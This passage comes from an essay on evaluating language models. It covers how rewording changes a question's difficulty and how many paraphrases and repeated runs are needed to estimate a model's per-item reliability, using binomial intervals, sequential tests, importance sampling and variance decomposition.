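By contrast, a reworded problem about souvenir hat pins kept all its numbers and relations, but its solve rate fell from 90% to 35%, a shift of about 2.8 on the logistic scale. If the wording were equally harder for every model, the same shift would lower a strong model's solve rate from 98% to about 75% (own calculations). So a shift in difficulty has almost no effect on a strong model's solve rate only when the shift is moderate.

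The condition about every model is also doubtful. The logistic model gives each item one difficulty for all solvers, but language models only partly agree about which problems are hard. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the original problems by solve rate, the rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.23 to 0.65. The test for invalid wordings will therefore give noisier results than the smooth curves suggest, and it works better with many models than with two or three.

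Some evidence suggests that changes in difficulty matter less when a model already solves nearly every problem. GPT-4 solved 98% of a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, and its solve rates for different wordings of the same problem had a standard deviation of 9.7 points. On the mathematics questions from MMLU, it solved 74% and the standard deviation was 21.3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo's standard deviation on those questions was 15.6 points, so the stronger model was not always less sensitive to wording.

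### How much do versions meant to be equal differ?

Exam writers often need many versions of a question, so that students can't pass the answers on, and they want every version to be equally hard. One method, *item cloning*, starts from a parent question and changes details that should not affect difficulty. Test designers call these details incidentals, and use the term radicals for details that should affect difficulty. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of the field, designers hypothesise that clones have statistically identical difficulty.

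Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, proposed a model that doesn't require this hypothesis to be true. It treats the clones of one parent as a family and lets their properties vary within it. Glas (2005), in *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, describes these properties as draws from a normal distribution attached to the parent. If we keep only difficulty and put wordings in place of clones, the difficulty of wording w of item i is

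d(i, w) = δ(i) + e(i, w).

Here δ(i) is the average difficulty of item i's wordings, and e(i, w) is the difference between wording w's difficulty and that average. The standard deviation of e, σ, measures how much the wordings differ in difficulty. If σ is 0.5, a model that has an even chance of answering correctly on a wording of average difficulty will have a chance between 0.38 and 0.62 on about two thirds of the wordings (own calculation). Averaging these chances over all the wordings gives θ.

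Estimates from real tests suggest that σ can be large. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* examined puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Changing only the type of wrong options lowered accuracy by an estimated 19.9%. After the analysis accounted for that and the other designed features, differences between clones still made up 35.1% of the variance in difficulty. The paper estimates this remainder at 0.620 on the difficulty scale, so a shift of 0.5 is not unusual for such puzzles. The puzzles contain no text, however, and the result shows only that a shared design doesn't guarantee equal difficulty.

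The medical exam is closer to rewording. Westacott and colleagues made four versions of each question by changing details such as the patient's age or the description of a symptom. They dropped four faulty questions. For 21 of the remaining 46, the share of students who answered correctly differed by at least 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions.

A question about kidney stones had one of the widest ranges, from 30% to 60%, a shift of about 1.25 on the logistic scale (own calculation). The team attributed this to whether the text included the textbook description of the pain as running from "loin to groin". A panel of experts rated how likely a barely competent student was to answer each version correctly, and their ratings for this question ranged only from 52% to 60%. The experts, who presumably don't need the textbook phrase to recognise a kidney stone, largely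 failed to foresee the effect of removing it. Expert annotators asked whether two wordings are equally hard may miss such differences too.

Each medical school took only one of the four exam papers, so differences between schools may explain some of the variation in the papers' average scores, which ranged from 55% to 65%. Those differences could account for much of a 15-point gap on a single question, but not a 30-point one. The changes were also larger than those in a paraphrase, because describing a patient's pain differently slightly changes the case history. The count of 21 in 46 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often a careful rewording would shift difficulty that much.

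More recent evidence looks more reassuring. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, used a language model with human oversight to write banks of physics problems that share concepts and solution structure. They used problems from 20 banks in midterm exams for a class of more than 220 students. In 75% of the banks, the problems showed no statistically reliable difference in difficulty.

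But a class of that size is too small to rule out moderate differences. For a problem that half the students solve, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 requires roughly 250 students per version (own calculation, at the 5% significance level). In this exam, fewer than 250 students were split among all the versions in a bank, and Liu and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of students sees each problem. The 75% therefore shows only that large differences were uncommon. The problems also differed in their numbers and in which quantity was unknown, so the failures in the other banks may not be due to wording.

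Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for students, by giving problem banks to 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For some banks, the problems that were hard for students were moderately likely to be hard for the models too. The models' wrong answers helped to locate ambiguous phrasing and easily missed verbal conditions, so testing models may be an easy way to find suspicious wordings, though it can't yet replace measuring how people do.

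### Does keeping the intent keep the difficulty?

Many robustness studies assume that a rewording that keeps a question's meaning also keeps its difficulty. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They argue that their paraphrases keep each question's intent and reasoning requirements, so any change in performance reflects the model's robustness and not altered difficulty.

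GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Researchers tested 34 models on them, from small ones that did no better than guessing to Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. Most scored lower on the paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wordings than on random mixtures of wordings, five did about equally well, and one did worse. The models' average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase, compared with about 0.59 on the originals (own calculation from the published table, which covers a somewhat larger set of questions).

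The models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. A τ of 0.9 means that about 5% of pairs of models switch order.

The paper's evidence for the premise comes entirely from the models' own answers. As Lunardi and colleagues added paraphrases, the average number of distinct answers per question rose, and it rose almost identically when they added the paraphrases in reverse order. They interpret this as a sign that the paraphrases stayed faithful to the originals. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and the number would also have risen if half the paraphrases had been invalid. The reverse-order result and the equal accuracies of 0.54 show that the fifth paraphrase behaves much like the first, but all five could be equally harder than the original.

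The instructions to GPT-4o mini give some reason to worry about this. Lunardi and colleagues told it to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?", and to complete sentence fragments naturally. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the model being tested must choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage. If GPT-4o mini finished the passage itself, the correct option might no longer fit. Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checks to future work, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

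The paper raises another possible explanation for the lower scores. If a model saw the benchmark in training, the original wording is unusually easy for it, and even a perfect paraphrase of equal difficulty would lower its score. The evidence for this is thin. Older benchmarks tended to have more models that scored better on the original wording, but the correlation of −0.33 was not statistically significant.

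If a paraphrase is somewhat harder for every model, scores fall but the rankings stay the same, so stable rankings don't show that the paraphrase kept the original difficulty. Lathrop and Cheng (2016), in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, found something similar in simulated exams. Ignoring differences in difficulty between clones of an item biased the item estimates but left the estimates of people's ability largely unaffected.

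The stable rankings also appear to conflict with Romanou and colleagues' report that a single type of change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams counted changes differently. Romanou and colleagues compared a handful of models, several of them closely matched, and presumably counted any change of order. With 34 models, τ can be 0.9 even when about 28 pairs have swapped order (own calculation).

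Lunardi and colleagues have published their questions, paraphrases and model answers, which would allow a better test of the premise. Someone could sort the paraphrases by how success changes with model strength, then read those on which the strongest models fail. The five weakest models would be no use for this because they averaged 24% on four-option questions, about the same as guessing, but the other 29 cover a wide range of ability.

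### Measure the shift or remove it first?

Researchers disagree about whether a robustness score should include shifts in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues think surface form should have only a marginal effect on whether a model solves a problem, so they count large swings in the solve rate as a lack of robustness. Romanou and colleagues also attribute every change in correctness between valid versions of an item to prompt sensitivity, even if some versions are harder for everyone. Counting these shifts makes practical sense because users don't adjust the difficulty of a question before they type it, so a model that fails on awkward phrasing will give some of them wrong answers.

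Exam designers usually want to estimate such shifts in difficulty and remove them, because it is unfair if students randomly given harder versions of a question get lower marks for the same knowledge. A similar objection applies to robustness tests. A person would also do worse on a convoluted question, so a language model's lower score on it doesn't show that the model depends on surface form in some special way.

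The disagreement is partly about which quantity to estimate. Suppose 80% of people solve an item in its original wording and 60% solve it when reworded, while a model's chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The model's *total loss* is 20 points. The results for people imply that the rewording raised the difficulty by 0.98 on the log-odds scale, so any solver who starts at 0.90 should fall to 0.77. About 13 points of the model's loss are therefore expected from the harder wording, and the remaining 7 points are an *excess loss* specific to the model (own calculation, with made-up results).

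Total loss is the natural measure for a company that wants to know how often its customers will get a wrong answer, provided that the test wordings resemble what those customers write. It can be calculated directly from θ, without results from people. But a claim that a model generalises badly, or understands less than its benchmark score suggests, must be based on the excess loss instead. Lunardi and colleagues draw conclusions about generalisation from what is in effect the total loss, which is valid only if their premise about difficulty is true.

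Excess loss depends on which group of solvers is the reference. People read past many typos, so if people are the reference, nearly all of a model's loss on misspelled questions is excess. If the reference is other language models that all do worse because of the same typos, the misspelled questions count as harder, and the score hides the weakness the models share. People are therefore the better reference for claims about understanding, but collecting their answers is expensive. At roughly 250 people per version to detect a shift of 0.5, a benchmark of 1,000 items with five wordings each would need well over a million human answers (own calculation). A team could more realistically collect human answers for a random sample of items and use them to estimate how much of the average loss comes from harder wording.

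## How many wordings does one question need?

Even if every wording of the tungsten question is valid and about as hard as the original, a researcher still has to decide how many to give the model. The number must be large enough for the count of correct answers to give a precise estimate of θ, the item's stability probability. The simplest calculation assumes that each wording is an independent random draw from the stated population and that the model always gives the same answer to the same wording. Faghih and colleagues tried to meet the second assumption by using deterministic decoding, which removes the random element from a model's replies. Other models and settings give answers that vary from run to run, which is why *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times. Real paraphrases also often resemble one another, so they may not be independent. The next section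 deals with both problems.

Under these assumptions, the chance of exactly c correct answers on k wordings follows the binomial formula:

P(c) = [k! / (c! (k − c)!)] θ^c (1 − θ)^(k − c).

The powers of θ and 1 − θ give the chance of one particular order of right and wrong answers, and the fraction counts the possible orders. For four correct out of five, the formula reduces to 5θ⁴(1 − θ). This peaks at 0.41 when θ = 0.8 and falls slowly on either side, so θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.95 both remain believable after the tungsten result.

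### From a count to an interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true θ in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method assumes that the observed share of correct answers, θ̂ = c/k, varies around θ in a bell curve (the normal distribution), and gives

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/k).

For four correct answers out of five, this interval runs from 0.45 to 1.15, although no probability can exceed 1. For five out of five, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, which would mean that the model never fails, although five correct answers can't establish that. With five wordings, every possible number of correct answers gives an interval that either has no width or extends below 0 or above 1 (own calculation).

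The central limit theorem guarantees the bell curve only as k grows. When θ is near 1, the distribution of θ̂ stays lopsided even at larger k, because θ̂ can fall well below θ but can't rise far above it. The formula also estimates the margin of error from the same few answers. An item with a θ of 0.9 has a 59% chance of a perfect record on five wordings, in which case the interval shrinks to the single point 1 and misses the true value. Overall, the textbook interval contains a θ of 0.9 only 40% of the time with five wordings and 65% of the time with ten (own calculations).

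Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several interval methods on simulated benchmarks. They sampled questions, but the arithmetic is the same for wordings of one question. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) for each accuracy, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also fell short. It fails when every answer is correct, because resampling five correct answers can only produce five correct answers.

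The *Wilson interval* repairs the formula by calculating the margin of error separately for each candidate value of θ. It keeps every θ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations. If θ were 0.9, for instance, the standard deviation with five wordings would be 0.13, so a perfect record would be less than one standard deviation away and 0.9 stays in the interval. If θ were 0.5, a perfect record would be 2.2 standard deviations away, so 0.5 drops out. Solving for the endpoints, with z = 1.96, gives

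[θ̂ + z²/(2k) ± z √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k).

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower endpoint is the θ at which the chance of c or more correct answers is 2.5%, and its upper endpoint is the θ at which the chance of c or fewer is 2.5%. If the model answers every wording correctly, the upper endpoint is 1.

| Correct answers | Textbook interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
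|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

*Own calculation, at 95% confidence.*

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one that initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. They consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. This is good advice for a benchmark score, but somewhat less so for the stability of a single item. Their main simulation spread the true values evenly between 0 and 1, whereas many items that a strong model can answer probably have a θ close to 1, where the Wilson interval is less dependable. With five wordings and a θ of 0.97, the 95% Wilson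 interval contains the true value only 86% of the time (own calculation), while the Clopper–Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time for every θ. Clopper–Pearson therefore seems the better choice for a claim that an item is stable.

The Bayesian method could also base its prior on the language model's results on other items. This would narrow the interval, but it requires a statistical model of how items differ, which a later section covers.

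### What a perfect record proves

A model with stability probability θ gets k wordings out of k right with a chance of θ^k. To find a lower bound on θ after such a record, we look for the value at which the record would have been a 5% coincidence. Setting θ^k = 0.05 and solving gives

θ_lower = 0.05^(1/k).

This is the Clopper–Pearson lower endpoint with the whole 5% error placed on one side. A one-sided bound makes sense here because a perfect record is clearly compatible with a θ of 1. The one-sided bound is slightly higher than the two-sided endpoint in the table above, which allows only 2.5% error at each end.

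| Wordings, all answered correctly | 95% lower bound on θ | Chance of this record if θ = 0.90 | Chance of this record if θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 12% | 82% |
| 29 | 0.90 | 5% | 75% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 299 | 0.99 | almost 0 | 5% |

*Own calculation.*

After five correct answers, the bound of 0.55 means that an item with a lower θ would produce five correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time. It isn't an estimate of θ. For larger k, the bound is close to 1 − 3/k, so halving the failure rate that a researcher wants to rule out roughly doubles the number of wordings needed.

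Requiring zero errors also rejects many items that meet the standard. An item with a θ of 0.99 is well above the 0.95 threshold, yet it has only a 55% chance of producing no errors in 59 wordings. Allowing one error rejects fewer of these items but requires more wordings. At most one error in 46 wordings shows that θ is above 0.90, and at most one in 93 shows that it is above 0.95 (own calculations). The researcher has to choose the number of permitted errors in advance. Someone who plans for 59 wordings with no errors, sees one error and then extends the test to 93 has given the item two chances to pass, so the chance of wrongly passing it can exceed 5%.

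### The number depends on the aim

Researchers test rewordings for at least three purposes: to estimate θ, to decide whether θ is above some threshold, or to find a wording on which the model fails. A sample large enough for one purpose can be far too small for another.

| Aim | True θ | Wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate θ within ±0.1 | near 0.9 | 35 |
| Estimate θ within ±0.1 | near 0.5 | 97 |
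| Estimate θ within ±0.05 | near 0.9 | 139 |
| Show that θ is above 0.90, with a 92% chance of success | 0.99 | 46 |
| Show that θ is above 0.90, with an 80% chance of success | 0.95 | about 180 |
| Find at least one failure, with a 95% chance of success | 0.5 | 5 |
| Find at least one failure, with a 95% chance of success | 0.8 | 14 |
| Find at least one failure, with a 95% chance of success | 0.95 | 59 |

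*Own calculation. The rows on estimation, and the one with about 180 wordings, use the normal approximation.*

The numbers for estimation come from setting the margin in the textbook formula to the desired value m and solving for k, which gives k = 1.96² θ(1 − θ)/m². That formula is acceptable for planning at this size, but not for reporting the result. If a model answers 32 of 35 wordings correctly, for example, the Wilson interval runs from 0.78 to 0.97. It is about as wide as planned, but it extends much further below the observed 0.91 than above it. A researcher who doesn't know θ in advance should plan for 97 wordings, or start with about 35 and add more if the answers are mixed.

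The number of wordings needed to decide whether θ exceeds a threshold depends mostly on how far θ is from that threshold. It is fairly easy to show that an item with a θ of 0.99 exceeds 0.90. If θ is 0.92, a study needs about 1,300 wordings to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.90 (own calculation). Such close cases are rarely worth settling, and a study loses little by reporting them as undecided.

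It takes few wordings to find a failure on a fragile item, because the chance of at least one failure in k random wordings is 1 − θ^k. If θ is 0.5, five wordings will produce at least one failure about 97% of the time. Someone who only wants to show that a failure exists can search for awkward wordings instead of sampling at random, but the results then no longer estimate θ, because the wordings don't represent the stated population.

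Some aims are even less demanding. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, consistently refuses harmful requests. It varied the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are) instead of the wording. It treated the most common verdict over 20 replies to a prompt as correct. A single reply matched that verdict 92.5% of the time, and the most common verdict among three replies matched it 95% of the time. The paper therefore recommends at least three samples per prompt.

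Three samples are enough for that purpose only on average, presumably because most prompts received nearly the same verdict every time. For an item with a θ of 0.6, where the model is usually right, the majority of three answers would be wrong 35% of the time (own calculation). Even when the majority is correct, three answers are too few to distinguish a θ of 0.6 from a θ of 0.99.

### Stopping early on fragile items

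Testing every item on a fixed number of wordings wastes effort on items that prove fragile after only a few. If the plan allows one error in 46 wordings, the researcher can stop at the second error without changing the plan's error rates, because the item has already failed. An item with a θ of 0.5 makes its second error after four wordings on average, and one with a θ of 0.8 after ten (own calculations).

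A *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can stop early on stable items too. It compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose we call an item stable if θ is 0.95 and fragile if θ is 0.70, and accept a 5% risk of error in each direction. After each answer, we update a running score, the logarithm of how much more likely the answers so far are under the stable hypothesis than under the fragile one:

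- A correct answer adds ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.305.
- A wrong answer subtracts ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.792.
- The test stops with the verdict "stable" when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and with the verdict "fragile" when it reaches −2.944.

An item is stable if the model gets the first ten wordings right, or if it makes only one error in the first 17. It is fragile if the second error comes within the first four wordings or the third within the first ten. The boundaries continue in the same way for longer runs.

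In the tungsten example, the model was right twice, wrong on the question about abbreviation, then right twice more. The score after these five answers is 4 × 0.305 − 1.792 = −0.57, far from either boundary. The verdict would be "stable" after twelve more correct answers in a row, or "fragile" after two more errors among the next five wordings.

| True θ | Average number of wordings before stopping | Share of items with the verdict "stable" |
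|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 4 to 5% |
| 0.85 | about 20 | about half |
| 0.95 | 14 | 97% |

*Own calculation.*

A test with a fixed number of wordings needs 24 to separate 0.95 from 0.70 with the same 5% risks (own calculation). The sequential test uses about 40% fewer wordings on the stable items and about 80% fewer on those with a θ of 0.5. The in-between items take the longest and their verdicts are nearly random, so it makes sense to set a maximum number of wordings and report any items still unresolved as undecided.

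Ten correct answers out of ten are enough for the verdict "stable", because the test only has to choose between 0.95 and 0.70, and ten correct answers make 0.70 unlikely. They don't show that θ is 0.95. The table of perfect records gives a lower bound of only 0.74 for ten, which is consistent with the verdict. A researcher who wants to claim that θ is above 0.90 has to set the fragile hypothesis at 0.90, which makes the test much longer.

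Early stopping also makes the raw share of correct answers a biased estimate of θ. If the first two answers are wrong, the test stops with a share of zero, even though the item's θ may be 0.5. Averaging these shares over a benchmark would bias its score, so the sequential test is better for sorting items than for estimating their θ. The wordings also have to be in random order. If a team tests light edits first and heavy rewrites later, many items will pass before the team reaches the rewrites.

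### What three to ten wordings can support

Published studies mostly use between three and ten wordings per item. After filtering, Faghih and colleagues kept an average of 8.44 rewordings per problem in their sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The average fell to 4.37 when GPT-5.4-mini, as a second judge, also had to accept each rewording, and to 7.30 when GPT-5 was the second judge. Srikanth and colleagues averaged nearly eight human-written rewordings per problem, and Lunardi and colleagues wrote five. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten versions of each of its 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model.

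Counting the original, the first of these sets averages a little over nine wordings per item, and the smallest averages a little over five. A perfect record gives a lower bound on θ of 0.72 with nine wordings and 0.55 with five (own calculations). Stricter filtering can therefore lower this bound, because it leaves fewer wordings per item.

Strict accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly on every wording tested. GPT-4.1 scored 70.0% on GSM8K by this measure, and Faghih and colleagues describe such items as "robust and reliable knowledge". The percentage accurately describes the wordings they tested, but for any one of these items, a perfect record on nine wordings rules out only a θ below about 0.7. An item that fails on one wording in ten would still have a 39% chance of a perfect record on nine (own calculation).

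A study that uses five wordings to pick out stable items will therefore also pick many unstable ones. Of 1,000 items that all have a θ of 0.8, about 328 would pass a five-wording test, 107 a ten-wording test and 12 a twenty-wording test (own calculation). A small study also cannot rank individual items, because the intervals for five out of five and four out of five overlap almost completely.

Small sets of wordings give much stronger evidence of fragility than of robustness. If the model always gives the same answer to a given wording, a single error on a valid wording proves that θ is below 1. If only one of five answers is correct, θ is below 0.66 with 95% confidence, and if five of ten are correct, it is below 0.78 (own calculations). A study with ten wordings can therefore identify particular questions on which a model is unreliable, but not those on which it is highly reliable.

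The binomial calculation also requires random draws, and some studies don't use them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open-weight models with five variants of each prompt, including a paraphrase, a reordering of the instructions, a version with three worked examples and a change of format. The researchers deliberately chose a different kind of change for each variant. Five correct answers out of five would show that an item survived those five changes, but wouldn't estimate θ for any single population. The study mostly compares accuracies over 500 examples per variant, and its design is reasonable for that.

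Most of the studies that used three to ten wordings per question were designed to measure a model's performance on a whole test, which needs fewer wordings per question because there are many questions. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how many resampled prompts such an evaluation needs. The objection to using so few wordings applies only when researchers draw conclusions about particular questions from the test score.

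Many tests could use more wordings. Running 59 wordings for each of 1,000 items takes 59,000 short queries, which is modest for a small model. Finding 59 valid wordings that really differ is probably harder, especially for a question as short as the one about tungsten.

### When failures are very rare

Engineers call a system that works 99.999% of the time "five nines" reliable. Showing that θ is above 0.99999 would take about 300,000 wordings without a single failure (own calculation), and estimating the failure rate would take even more. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about ten million random draws to estimate a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

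Their method reduces the number of samples needed by drawing inputs likely to cause failures more often, then correcting for the oversampling. They took nine maths problems from GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for names, objects and numbers. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total and two fractions. Filling in the blanks gave roughly 100,000 problems per template. To remove chance errors, they had a model answer each problem several times and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie for most common.

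The failures clustered strongly around particular values. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 run with low reasoning effort, about 82% of failures on the juggling template occurred when the second fraction was 2/7. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from 2024, 86% of failures on a template about coffee occurred when the recipe used one part water, because the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons without being asked.

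The *cross-entropy method* finds such clusters automatically:

1. Draw a batch of problems with every value of every blank equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Work out how often each value occurs among the failures, and shift the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds, then mix in some uniform sampling so that no problem becomes impossible to draw.
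4. Draw problems from the final distribution and estimate the failure rate with weights that undo the oversampling.

If P(Z) is the original probability of problem Z, Q(Z) is its new probability, and f(Z) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N draws is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ f(Z) P(Z)/Q(Z).

For example, the second fraction in the juggling template has 31 possible values. If the new distribution gives 2/7 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/31, and doesn't change how the other blanks are filled, each failure with 2/7 counts as (1/31)/(1/2), or about 0.065 of a failure (own calculation). This technique, *importance sampling*, gives the right answer on average, and gives a narrower interval than uniform sampling when the new distribution produces many informative failures.

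The abstract reports a reduction of up to 156-fold in the number of problems needed. That figure comes from a single case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (a small Google model from 2025) on one template with 16 answers per problem. With eight answers per problem, the reduction in the same case was 2.75-fold. Across the 17 combinations of model and template that the team tested with the largest number of answers per problem, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold, and one combination showed no reduction (own calculation from the published table, at the lowest share of uniform sampling). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when errors are spread out and may work less well with a single answer per problem.

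The method can also target likely failures only if some failures appear in the early rounds. Otherwise, the drawing probabilities stay uniform. This happened with several easy templates, where the team found no failures and used the upper bound for a perfect record. With a million draws and a two-sided 99% interval, that bound is a failure rate of 0.00053%. But the draws reused a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so they carry less information than a million fresh answers. The team's lowest nonzero estimate of a failure rate was 0.017%, which is 17 times too high for five nines (own calculation).

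These results are for varied problems, not paraphrases. Changing a number in a template usually changes the correct answer, so the 100,000 versions are different items in the sense used here, and their failure rate is not 1 − θ for any one of them. Applying the method to paraphrases would require a set of wordings whose probabilities of being drawn are known, which a language model writing freely doesn't supply. A researcher might instead use the tone and structure cues that Faghih and colleagues gave their generator, by learning which cues lead to failures, using those cues more often and reweighting the results to match the cues' original probabilities. This would save wordings only if failures cluster by cue as strongly as they cluster by number in the maths templates, and neither study shows that they do.

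## What if answers vary from run to run, or the wordings resemble each other?

A model may answer "What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?" with "W" and then, when asked the identical question again, with "Tu". A researcher who runs each wording only once can't tell this variation from sensitivity to wording.

### Different answers to the same words

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and the program running the model usually picks one at random, favouring high scores more strongly at a low temperature. *One Run Is Not Enough* put 41 data-science questions to GPT-4o 100 times each at temperature 1. On some of the harder questions, fully correct and failed answers were almost equally common, so the paper compares a single run on them to a coin toss.

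A model's reply often changes from run to run even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the highest-scoring token and the reply should stay the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

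Rounding can make a model's answer vary from run to run. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 when worked from left to right, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but to 0.1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same question can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and the rest of the reply depends on which token is chosen. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the random picks (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

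Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical, but in a separate speed test the routines increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running open models. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can get repeatable replies this way, but more slowly. Commercial services usually don't guarantee repeatable replies.

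A model's text can change from run to run while its answer stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that switching the software component that computes attention, one of a model's main operations, altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts, but he treats the effect on scores as a separate question. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 876 harmful requests at temperature zero, with five random seeds for each. The five replies differed on 26.6% of the requests, but the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed on only 5.1%. Some of the changes in verdict came from the grader. The same paper reports that with Qwen 2.5 7B the verdict changed on 81 requests, and on at least nine of these the model had given the same reply all five times.

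Rounding probably matters little for a one-word answer like "W". It matters more when a model writes long reasoning before it answers, because a long text has more near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, with the model always picking the top token. On a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations when the computer stored numbers in a common 16-bit format, and almost none with 32 bits.

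### Two sources of variance

Give each wording w its own success probability p(w), the share of correct answers the model would give if we repeated that wording indefinitely at the same settings. θ is then the average of p(w) over the population of wordings. Two quantities describe how answers vary around it:

- V_b, the variance between wordings, is the variance of p(w).
- V_r, the run-to-run variance, is the average of p(w)(1 − p(w)).

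Suppose we draw k wordings at random, run each one r times, and estimate θ by the share of correct answers, θ̂. The variance of this estimate is

Var(θ̂) = V_b/k + V_r/(kr).

The first term comes from which wordings we happened to draw, and only adding new wordings reduces it. The second comes from random variation across the kr individual runs.

V_b and V_r sum to θ(1 − θ), so with one run per wording the variance is θ(1 − θ)/k, as in the binomial calculation. The intervals for independent wordings are therefore still correct when answers vary from run to run, as long as each wording gets a single run. They are too narrow if a researcher runs each of 20 wordings twice and counts the results as 40 independent answers.

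With a fixed budget of Q queries, k equals Q/r, and the formula becomes

Var(θ̂) = (r V_b + V_r)/Q.

This rises with r whenever the wordings differ at all. Repeating a wording reduces only the random variation between runs, whereas using that run on a new wording also reduces the variation from the choice of wordings.

But with one run per wording, we can't separate variation between wordings (V_b) from variation between runs of the same wording (V_r). Suppose a model answers 16 of 20 wordings correctly. It may always succeed on 80% of wordings and always fail on the rest, in which case V_b is 0.16 and V_r is 0. Or it may succeed 80% of the time on every wording, in which case V_b is 0 and V_r is 0.16. The difference matters to users because repeating a failed question can help only in the second case. In the first, they would have to rephrase it.

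Running each wording twice lets us tell these cases apart. Suppose we run 20 wordings of the tungsten question twice each, and the model is right both times on 14 wordings, right once on four and wrong both times on two. That makes 32 correct answers out of 40, so θ̂ is 0.80. With two runs, half the share of wordings that get one right and one wrong answer is an unbiased estimate of V_r, here ½ × 4/20 = 0.10. The 20 observed success rates (1, 0.5 or 0) have a sample variance of 0.116. Run-to-run variation contributes V_r/2 = 0.05 of this, which leaves about 0.066 for V_b. The standard error of θ̂ is the square root of 0.066/20 + 0.10/40, or 0.076.

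The table uses these estimates to compare ways of spending the same 40 queries.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of θ̂ | Can it separate V_b from V_r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.064 | no |
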